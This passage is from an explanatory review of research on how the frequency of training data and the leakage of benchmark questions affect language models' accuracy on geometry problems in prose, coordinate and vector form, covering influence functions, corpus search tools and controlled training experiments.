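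The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of shorter training. Deleting a random 30 per cent of C4 would have been a better control. Still, they describe the second model as only slightly worse overall, so shorter training is unlikely to explain the large drops on common facts.

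They also found that document counts for the same trivia questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five corpora, so a fact that is rare in one large collection tends to be rare in the others. This supports using C4 as a stand-in for unpublished training text, as McCoy and colleagues did in their cipher study. It is unknown whether the frequency of mathematical notation is as consistent across corpora.

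The answers to most GeoRepEval problems can be calculated, and frequency seems to predict performance less well on tasks of this kind. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, also measured term frequency, counting how often a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer occur in the same document. They used the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile. The models' output probabilities followed the counts most closely on trivia questions and less closely on MMLU, a mixed test of knowledge and reasoning.

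Larger Pythia models generally did better on questions with more of these pairs, including grade-school maths problems. But they solved fewer than 5 per cent of the maths problems, so the researchers instead scored how closely the models' working resembled the reference solution. A higher score doesn't mean more answers were right.

The MMLU results also show that a count can correlate with difficulty by accident. Small models scored below 10 per cent on questions with around 150 phrase pairs, although guessing would give 25 per cent. The researchers read those questions and found that an unusually large share involved mathematics and reasoning.

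### Documents that teach a method

Counting pairs of words can't show how many documents demonstrate a method, since a worked example may share no numbers with the question. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead started from the model's answers and looked for the documents that had made them more likely. Their results are relevant to how often methods appear in training data, although the study did not count methods across a whole corpus.

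The direct way to measure a document's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the probability of an answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, in three steps:

1. Calculate how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of the answer. This list of numbers is the answer's gradient.
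2. Calculate the same list for the document. It shows how training on the document would push the parameters.
3. Compare the two lists, after correcting for how strongly the rest of the training text resists a change in each direction.

In symbols,

$$\text{influence} \approx \nabla \log p(\text{answer})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(\text{document}),$$

where each $\nabla$ is a gradient and $H$, the Hessian, describes that resistance. The influence is positive if training on the document would push the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

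Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model, both times in pieces spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one.

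For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained the result of a step in the calculation, but these documents didn't rank among the most influential. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

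The researchers identified 20 documents that taught how to calculate a slope, 13 with equations and 7 with code. At least one of these was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, although the model was only asked to answer a maths question.

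This suggests that a method learned in one notation can help with a problem in another. If so, the scarcity of vector problems matters less than it seems, because a model could also learn the cross product from physics notes or graphics code. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports similar transfer in later training. It applied influence functions to Llama 3 8B, trained on a mixture of mathematics and code, and found that some code examples helped with mathematics and vice versa.

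But Ruis and colleagues did not pose the same slope question in two notations, so they did not measure how much practice in one notation helps with the other. Transfer between notations would not make up for a lack of practice with a procedure either. For example, a model does not learn to expand a cross product from a million examples of computing a triangle's area as half of base times height, whatever notation they use.

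The study has other limits. The researchers chose types of mathematics on which the models were at least 80 per cent accurate, so the results are weak evidence about failures. They also did not examine the influence of post-training, and they looked at only a small sample of the pretraining text. They acknowledge that the documents most important for reasoning could be too rare to appear in such a sample, but consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant.

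Influence scores can also mislead. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed text containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact from the training data and retrained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. After confirming that the retrained model no longer handled the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed text. The highest-scoring documents were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. A document might therefore score highly for a slope question because it uses the same symbols, not because it teaches the method. Ruis and colleagues partly guarded against this with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between them. They also concluded that some of the correlation between mathematical questions came from how the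 steps were formatted.

### Searching a corpus for strings

Anyone can now count strings in several open corpora with *Infini-gram* (2024), a search engine for collections of a trillion tokens or more. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. This sorting groups all occurrences of a phrase such as "cross product" together. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the list, then calculates the count from their positions in it. For the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, each search would take about 43 halvings.

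OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to connect a model's answer to its training text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the answer into tokens, finds the longest exact match in the corpus starting at each word, and discards any match that is part of a longer one. In a biography of the singer Celine Dion, for example, it finds the phrase "performing at a young age and gained".

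Both tools match strings, not meaning. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how this affects tracing code whose variables have been renamed. Every new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method at ranking the true source near the top.

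Mathematical notation has the same problem. A textbook might write one side of the triangle as 5**i** + 0**j**, (5, 0), ⟨5, 0⟩ or a column of two numbers, and LaTeX has several commands for each. A search for one of these misses the rest. Searching for the letters i and j alone would also find loop counters in programs and uses of i for the square root of −1.

A remedy is to label the text by meaning before counting. *LMEnt* (2025) does this for people, places and other entities, labelling about 400 million mentions, including indirect ones, in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Nobody appears to have labelled a training corpus this way for mathematical methods.

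### Newer counts and reasoning

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2 13B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on common and rare versions of four tasks. The rare arithmetic problems used longer numbers, decimals or binary, in which 300 is written 100101100. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.0 per cent on the common versions to 25.6 per cent on the rare ones.

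All of these changes also make a calculation longer or more awkward. The binary version comes closest to a new encoding, but the reported score combines it with the others. Rarer versions weren't always harder. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it capitalised 26.7 per cent of book titles correctly under the usual rules and 53.1 per cent under an unusual rule of capitalising only the last word.

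Li and colleagues argue that written reasoning widens the accuracy gap between common and rare versions. On bare calculations, the gap was 50.5 points with reasoning and 22.0 without it. But without reasoning, the model solved only 33.3 per cent of the common calculations, so the gap could not exceed 33.3 points. The gap was about 56 per cent of the model's score on the common version with reasoning, and 66 per cent without it. By that measure, reasoning made the model slightly less sensitive to the switch from common to rare versions.

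They also used counts to explain individual errors. For each wrong token, they compared the probabilities of the model's twenty most likely candidates with how often each candidate follows the same preceding words in the corpus, which is term frequency for short phrases. In one answer, the model counted a fruit incorrectly and wrote "appearing 5 times", and its probabilities closely tracked how common phrases like "appearing 5" are. The researchers attribute up to 67 per cent of wrong tokens mainly to such phrases, rather than to associations with the question or with earlier parts of the answer. But they assigned each error to whichever of the three had the strongest correlation, even if none of them caused it.

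They may also have searched the wrong text. They describe OLMo 2's pretraining corpus as Dolma 1.7, but Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify it as OLMo-mix-1124 in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, which tracked how often country names had appeared at each stage of the model's training.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured term frequency for whole vocabularies. They compared how common each word is in a test with how common it is in a corpus, using the cross-entropy

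$$-\sum_{w} Q(w)\log P(w),$$

where $Q(w)$ is the word's share of the test and $P(w)$ its share of the corpus. The value is lower when the corpus devotes more of its text to the words in the test. The researchers trained models from scratch on four corpora, and a lower value went with higher accuracy on all ten tests. In a further experiment, they kept only the documents in one corpus that best matched a group of tests. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 points for each bit by which the value fell, while four other tests showed no such trend.

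This comparison controls for the model and the amount of training, which most studies of frequency don't. But the tests mainly cover science facts, common sense and likely endings for a text, and the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability, so they provide little evidence about long calculations.

### Counting formats instead of words

Testing directly whether training data explains the GeoRepEval results would require counting the vector and Euclidean problems in a training corpus. No such count seems to have been published. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) classifies web pages by topic and format, using a small model that imitates Llama 3.1 405B's classifications. Its 24 formats include tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, but none concerns mathematical notation, and mathematics falls under the broad topic of science and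 technology. A lesson on the area of a triangle would therefore receive the same labels whether or not it used vectors.

*Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) comes closest to counting mathematical formats. It reports a search of about 82 trillion tokens of web text for lists of phrases typical of equations, program code and step-by-step explanation, which are ways of writing a solution rather than a problem. In the curated part of the text, equation phrases appeared 69.6 million times, step-by-step phrases 18.4 million times and code phrases 0.6 million times. Asking five reasoning models to start by writing down the governing equations raised accuracy by 5.8 points over step-by-step prompting and 8.4 points over asking for code.

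The order of the gains matches the order of the counts, but the counts depend heavily on which phrases the researchers listed. The LaTeX command for one half alone accounts for 23.9 million of the equation matches. The equation phrases were 121 times as common as the code phrases in the curated part, but only 19 to 61 times as common in unfiltered web text. Web text also excludes the separate collections of code that developers commonly add to training data. Nitarach and colleagues call the evidence correlational. In a sample of the remaining failures, 73 per cent had the right equation and went wrong later, much like the vector solutions in GeoRepEval.

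How developers extract text from web pages and PDFs also affects counts of notation. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, measured headings, list markers and similar markup in thirteen corpora, and reports that none of the major corpora documents how much of this markup it contains. C4 includes only lines that end in punctuation such as a full stop. That rule removes most headings and would also remove an equation on its own line. Mathematical notation may therefore be rarer in C4 than in its source web pages.

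Olmo 3 would be a good choice for a proper count, because its training text is public at every stage. Researchers could have a strong language model label a sample of geometry passages, then train a small classifier to label the rest, as Wettig and colleagues did. Each passage would need one label for the question's format and another for the solution's method, since a vector problem may have a Euclidean solution. The researchers would count worked solutions separately from passing mentions, and pretraining text separately from text used in later stages. They would also have to run GeoRepEval on Olmo 3, which was not among the eleven models originally tested.

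Small classification errors could badly distort the result. Suppose that among 100,000 passages, 1,000 contain Euclidean problems and 100 contain vector problems. If the classifier finds all of them but also wrongly assigns each label to 1 per cent of the passages without that type of problem, it will count 1,990 Euclidean and 1,099 vector passages. A true ratio of ten to one would appear to be less than two to one. The researchers could correct for this by checking a sample by hand.

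Other flaws in the count are harder to correct. Euclidean problems often depend on a diagram, which is lost when software extracts the text, so some of the counted passages would be impossible to solve and of little use as training examples. Extraction can also strip the arrows and bold type that mark vectors, which would hide vector problems from the classifier.

Even an accurate count would give only three totals to compare with three accuracy scores, and two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. Counting worked examples of the method behind each of the 158 problems would be a much better test, because researchers could then check whether the vector gap is largest on the problems whose vector method is rarest.

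## Leaked test questions and familiarity with a format

A model may do better on a common encoding because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in its training data. If the training data included the questions with their answers, the model needs no special fluency in the format. This would be an effect of item frequency, or how often particular questions appear, whereas the counts in the previous section mostly concerned words and formats. Questions from popular textbooks are obvious candidates for contamination.

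Contamination alone can create a gap in accuracy between encodings. Suppose a model can solve half of any set of geometry problems, whether they are written in prose or in vectors. A researcher tests it on 100 problems in both forms. The prose versions of 30 problems appeared in a textbook the model was trained on, and it remembers all 30 answers. The vector versions are all new to it. The table shows how many problems the model would solve in each form.

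| | Problems | Solved in prose | Solved in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose version in the training text | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Neither version in the training text | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 50 |

The model scores 15 points higher on prose, although it is equally good at both formats. More generally, if a share $q$ of the prose versions leaked and the model would solve a share $a$ of them without help, then

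$$\text{gap} = q\,(1-a),$$

because remembering an answer only helps on problems the model would otherwise fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 46 per cent of the vector problems in GeoRepEval and 14 points more in Euclidean form. If it remembered the answers to about a quarter of the Euclidean versions (0.14 divided by 0.54), that would be enough to produce the whole gap.

### How researchers look for leaked questions

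The standard check for leaked questions is to search the training text for strings it shares with the test. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. This is fast, but it misses reworded questions. In one of the paper's examples, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". After similar changes to the rest of the question, even a search for shared runs of ten words finds nothing. Changing the notation, as in the prose and vector versions of the triangle problem, alters the text far more than rewording does.

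Looser searches catch some of what exact matching misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that also accepts near matches, lists 36 test questions that only its inexact search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several were duplicates in meaning. Another method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity threshold is hard to choose, because one that is too strict misses rewordings and one that is too loose flags unrelated questions on the same subject. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings to find the closest matches and had GPT-4 judge each one.

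All these searches require access to the training text. Without it, researchers can give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues point out that a model might do this without having seen the question, and that a model trained on reworded copies would fail.

Another approach is to write a twin test, a set of new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Lower accuracy on the new questions suggests that the old ones leaked, even if only in paraphrased form. But the new questions may instead be harder, and this comparison would not detect a leak that helps with both sets.

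Researchers can also compare accuracy on problems published before and after a model's training data was collected. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems to allow this comparison. The comparison is imperfect because a new problem may restate an old one in different words or notation, and problems from different years may differ in difficulty.

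### New versions of a grade-school test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a test made to resemble GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems mentioned earlier. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models. The problems match those in GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

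The new problems seem to match GSM8K well. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models hardly dropped at all. Zhang and colleagues think the leading models were probably strong enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The formula above supports this, because a model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided can gain only five points even if every question leaks. Even the models with large drops could do more than recite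 answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

The researchers also checked whether leaks caused the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A version of Mistral 7B trained on synthetic mathematics had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training text. A few leaked questions may therefore do little to raise a score. Developers can inflate a score without a leak, by collecting training data that resembles the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

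In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For most of the 25 models they tested, accuracy on the original questions was towards the high end of the range of scores on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, as we would expect if the questions had leaked, because a remembered answer remains correct when only the names change. But we would also expect this if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

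The arithmetic was harder in the new versions. In the template shown in the paper, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, whereas the original question had 62. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, which notes this difference, estimates that the larger numbers in this one template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by about 4.5 points through addition errors. That model's score dropped 5.9 points across all the templates. The same analysis found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

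Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in accuracy for eight. They confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset. After they controlled for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

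These critics have shown that the evidence for a general drop is weak, but there may still have been one. With only 100 original questions, the margin of error around a score of 80 per cent is about eight points either way, so a real drop of five points could easily go undetected.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported much larger drops, of up to 65 per cent, when they added an irrelevant remark to each question, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with newly written remarks, because the originals were never released. A second model judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be truly irrelevant. On questions with those 117 remarks, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by no more than two points, within the margin of error. Many of the earlier failures may therefore have come from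 reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

### Leaks in other words and other notations

Yang and colleagues showed how much a reworded leak can help by training models on rewritten copies of test questions, then testing them on the originals. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the larger model in each experiment. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and its translated copies were in the programming language C.

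| Test | Model | Before | After reworded copies | After translated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) |

Translation into Chinese preserved 26 of the 31 points gained from leaked test questions on MMLU, while translation into C preserved only 12 of 45 on HumanEval. No one seems to have run the same experiment on geometry problems written in prose and as vectors, so it is unclear which result they would resemble more.

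If a leaked prose question also helps the model solve the vector version, the gap between its scores on the two versions will understate how much leaked. In the invented example, suppose the model recognised ten of the 30 leaked problems in vector form. It would then solve 55 vector problems instead of 50, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 10, even though the same number of questions had leaked.

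These were extreme conditions, since the models trained on rewritten copies of the test itself, making 16 passes through them for MMLU. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied how often such copies occur naturally. They searched 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text, and all of its post-training text, for what they call semantic duplicates, items that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model how to solve it. They used embeddings to find the closest matches, then had a language model judge them.

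Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Standard filters, even combined, caught only 10.9 per cent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP duplicates. Ordinary filtering also missed exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected this.

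The study defined duplicates broadly to include training examples that pose a more general problem than the test question. Almost any Python course would contain a duplicate of a basic exercise such as flattening a nested list. A textbook's Euclidean problem might also count as a duplicate of its vector version, but the study searched only for duplicates of programming and logic test questions, so it provides no count for geometry.

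Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how such duplicates affect accuracy. They used MuSR, a set of 250 multi-step reasoning problems, because they had found no duplicates of it in the data they searched. They trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each problem in one half of MuSR, and compared them with models trained on clean data. The duplicates raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on that half and by 10 to 11 points on the other. For Olmo 3, part of the difference on the other half arose because the clean model got worse during training.

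This result makes it harder to separate the effect of leaked questions from that of fluency with a format. The models had seen no copies of the second half of MuSR, so they must have learned something general from the duplicates, such as how these problems are built or how to lay out a solution. What Olmo 3 learned did not carry over to a different set of detective puzzles, although it scored close to chance on them throughout. Leaking some textbook problems could likewise make a model better at others in the same style, which would look like fluency in Euclidean geometry.

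Exact copies sometimes have a narrower effect than reworded ones. Training Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other. With semantic duplicates, which reword the questions, the gains were 8.7 and 7.2 points. On MBPP at least, the model mostly learned particular answers from exact copies, but it learned something about the whole set from reworded ones.

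### How quickly a leak fades

A leaked question matters less if the model has forgotten it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted test questions at random points in the pretraining text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with questions from seven tests. In both, more copies raised accuracy more, and the gain faded as training continued on other text. With 144 copies of each question, the gain was still statistically significant after the models had trained on five times the recommended amount of text for their size.

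That recommendation, known as the Chinchilla rule, is about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, five times that amount is 700 billion tokens, less than an eighth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Such a model may therefore have forgotten a textbook question that appeared a few times early in pretraining. It would forget a question more slowly if many websites had copied it, and would have little time to forget one that appeared in post-training. Bordt and colleagues studied only exact copies in pretraining, so their results may not apply to reworded questions or later stages of training.

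Large models trained on a lot of text can still memorize test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined Qwen2.5, a family of models that did surprisingly well on the competition problems in MATH-500. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each question, it reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time, compared with about 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model could not complete any questions this way on a test released after Qwen2.5, so skill at guessing how mathematics questions end doesn't explain why it could complete those in MATH-500.

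### Leakage and fluency in GeoRepEval

Jawandhia and colleagues took 62 of GeoRepEval's problems from the NCERT textbooks, 53 from RD Sharma and 43 from RS Aggarwal. These books are widely used, so some of the problems may well be in the models' training text. Gemini Pro wrote the other two versions of each problem for the test, and the models are unlikely to have seen those.

Leaked test questions would improve a model's performance on whichever version the textbook printed, while familiarity with a format would improve it on any problem written in that format, wherever the problem came from. The two explanations therefore predict different results in several tests.

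| Test | If leaked questions cause the gap | If format fluency causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the textbook printed in vector form | The vector version does best | The Euclidean version still does best |
| The same problems with new numbers | The gap mostly disappears | The gap remains |
| The first part of a textbook question as a prompt | The model often completes it word for word | The model rarely does |
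| Newly written problems in all three forms | There is little or no gap | The gap remains |

The critics of *GSM-Symbolic* showed that new numbers have to be as easy as the old ones. For the triangle, legs of 6 and 11 would be a fair replacement for 5 and 12, but 67 and 118 would not. The last test could also mislead if the model had learned the textbooks' general style from a leak, because the gap would remain even on new problems.

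GeoRepEval's published data can't be used for the first comparison because it doesn't mark which version of each problem is the textbook's own. That version may not always be the Euclidean one, since the books cover the last four years of school, which include coordinate geometry and vectors. Gemini Pro also wrote some of the problems. GeoRepEval doesn't report accuracy for each textbook series either, which might have shown whether the most widely copied books had the largest gaps.

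The published counts allow a partial test of this. If only the Euclidean versions leaked and a model is equally fluent in all three forms, it should do equally well on coordinates and vectors, since both are new to it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 24 problems in coordinates that it failed in vectors, and 7 the other way round. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. For DeepSeek Chat, the split was 22 to 9. Leaked Euclidean questions can't explain these differences, although leaked coordinate questions could.

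The smaller models' results fit the leakage account better. Between the coordinate and vector versions, LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 12 problems only in coordinates and 11 only in vectors, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 13 only in coordinates and 16 only in vectors. Both models did better on the Euclidean versions. Leaked Euclidean questions would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to do better with prose than with symbols.

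The convert-then-solve test doesn't show which explanation is correct either. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored so high on it that leaked questions could have added almost nothing to their scores, so the gap would have closed under both explanations.

Jawandhia and colleagues mention a different contamination risk, since Gemini Pro wrote the new versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the models tested. One model's wording may be familiar to others in its family. If this helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, it should have narrowed the gap between its scores on the textbook's wording and on the new versions. But its gap between Euclidean and vector problems was 13 points, almost as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's, so any advantage was probably small.

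The researchers have since put all 474 prompts online. Models trained after April 2026 may have had every version in their training data, so a smaller gap in those models would be poor evidence that they had become better at handling vectors.

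## Experiments that change the training data

With corpus counts, researchers can only compare common questions with rare ones, which may also be harder. Training experiments avoid this problem by training two models on different text and comparing their scores on the same test. The questions' difficulty affects both models equally, so it can't explain a difference in their scores. Kandpal and colleagues did this for facts by deleting documents from C4 and retraining their model. Other researchers have since done it for solution methods and problem wordings.

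Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use tiny models. The two most informative experiments used models with 100 million and 163 million parameters, while the smallest models in GeoRepEval have 7 billion.

### Zoo problems and school problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, came closest to varying an encoding. They asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new or only strengthens what it learned in pretraining. They trained their models entirely on arithmetic problems written by a program so that they could control everything the models saw.

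The program first generates a dependency graph, a network in which some quantities have fixed values and the rest are calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations, from 2 to 20, sets the difficulty. The program then turns the graph into a story with a worked solution. In context A the quantities are animals in zoos, and in context B they are schools in various cities. The same graph can be turned into either story, so the calculation doesn't depend on the context. The two contexts are like the everyday costumes in EHOP. Switching between them is a milder change than switching from prose to vectors, because both are ordinary English.

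The main experiment had three steps:

1. Pretrain four models on 10 billion tokens each. School problems made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the text, and all of them had just two operations. The rest were zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations.
2. Give every model the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of all difficulties, half of them about zoos and half about schools.
3. Test the models on school problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 128 attempts gets the answer and every intermediate step right.

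Models whose pretraining data contained 0 or 0.1 per cent school problems failed to transfer their skill to such problems. Those with 1 or 10 per cent succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The researchers reported a benefit of up to 60 percentage points.

All four models practised on about 100,000 school problems during reinforcement learning, so the two that failed did not lack exposure by the end. They couldn't learn from it, because a model that never solves a school problem never earns a reward. This is consistent with the training records, in which the reward did not rise for the models that started with the least exposure.

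Exposure here means the share of pretraining text made up of solved two-operation problems about schools. It mostly measures format frequency. Procedure frequency hardly varied, because all four models were trained on the same arithmetic in zoo problems.

The result also makes two of the explanations for accuracy gaps harder to separate. A model that can do the arithmetic in problems about zoos but not schools has the skill but doesn't use it when the wording changes. In this experiment, it fails because the pretraining text contained too few school problems.

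### When a tenth of a per cent is enough

The 1 per cent figure is not a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1 and 1 per cent. In another experiment, the school problems instead covered every difficulty from 2 to 20 operations. There, 0.1 per cent was enough for the model to transfer much of its skill to schools, even when its reinforcement learning consisted only of zoo problems. A few hard worked examples may therefore help more than many easy ones, and a simple count of vector problems would not show this.

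A further experiment varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning from none to all, while two-operation school problems always made up 1 per cent of the pretraining text. The model barely improved on school problems when the share was 0 or 1 per cent, but its pass@128 rose by more than 76 points when the share was 10 per cent. Larger shares added little. Performance on zoo problems held steady even when the model trained only on school problems in this stage. So developers could make up for sparse pretraining by including enough of an encoding in post-training, provided that the model already has some ability with that encoding.

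These results are hard to apply to the vector gap. The researchers built the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, from their own synthetic text, and some of its 2,200 tokens probably occur only in school problems. A model pretrained without any such problems would therefore have learned nothing about those tokens before reinforcement learning began. Large models, in contrast, have all been trained on many examples of **i**, **j** and "cross product".

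The other feature is the generous scoring, pass@128, which counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is correct. GeoRepEval gave each model only one attempt per problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved 46 per cent of the vector problems, so it can solve them, but not reliably.

### Learning which country is larger

Chan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simpler task, mixed into real web text. Their models had to complete sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on two passes through a billion tokens, mostly from the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2. They replaced a small share of this text with solved comparisons worded exactly like the test.

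To find out how a model chose its answers, the researchers used a regression to predict them from three things: which country the training text had mentioned more often so far, which one came first in the question, and which one was larger. They then left out each of these in turn. If the regression's predictions became much worse without country size, for example, the model was probably using country size.

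The models went through up to three phases. They first chose the country they had seen more often, then mostly chose a country by its position in the question, and finally chose the larger one. The table shows how the share of solved comparisons affected the outcome over about 7,560 training steps.

| Share of solved comparisons | Tokens per pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The model keeps choosing by position |
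| 0.01 per cent | 100,000 | The model keeps choosing by position |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 million | Choice by actual size appears after about 2,500 steps |
| 1 per cent | 10 million | Choice by actual size appears within 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

When the researchers withheld a fifth of the country pairs from training, a model whose training data included 1 per cent comparisons learned to choose by size on those pairs too, so it had not just memorised the solved comparisons. It had still seen each country in other comparisons, and could have learned from them roughly where the country ranks.

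Chan and colleagues also changed how often each country appeared. Country names follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. The OLMo 2 corpus mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. In the small models' Zipfian training text, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest, and in a more even version it appeared 11 times as often. With the more even text, the phase in which the models chose the familiar country nearly disappeared, and they learned the correct comparison sooner.

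Models trained on Zipfian text also still favored familiar names after the first phase. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. A shortage of training examples can thus have a gradual effect on accuracy as well as a sudden one.

This experiment is less like a change of encoding than the one with zoos and schools. Country names are terms, and varying how often they appear doesn't change how the question is written. Adding solved comparisons increases exposure to the test's format, but also to the method and, apart from the withheld pairs, to the exact questions. The results can't show which of these mattered most.

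### The same phases in larger models

Chan and colleagues looked for the three phases in four OLMo 2 models, using copies the developers had saved during pretraining. Nobody had added solved comparisons to these models' training text. All four went through the frequency phase and then the position phase, but only the two larger ones learned to compare areas.

| OLMo 2 model | Pretraining tokens | Choice by actual area appears | Final accuracy |
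|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.0 trillion | never | 61 per cent |
| 7B | 3.9 trillion | never | 65 per cent |
| 13B | 5.0 trillion | after about 1 trillion tokens | 74 per cent |
| 32B | 5.0 trillion | after about 400 billion tokens | 85 per cent |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and choosing the more familiar country does somewhat better because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

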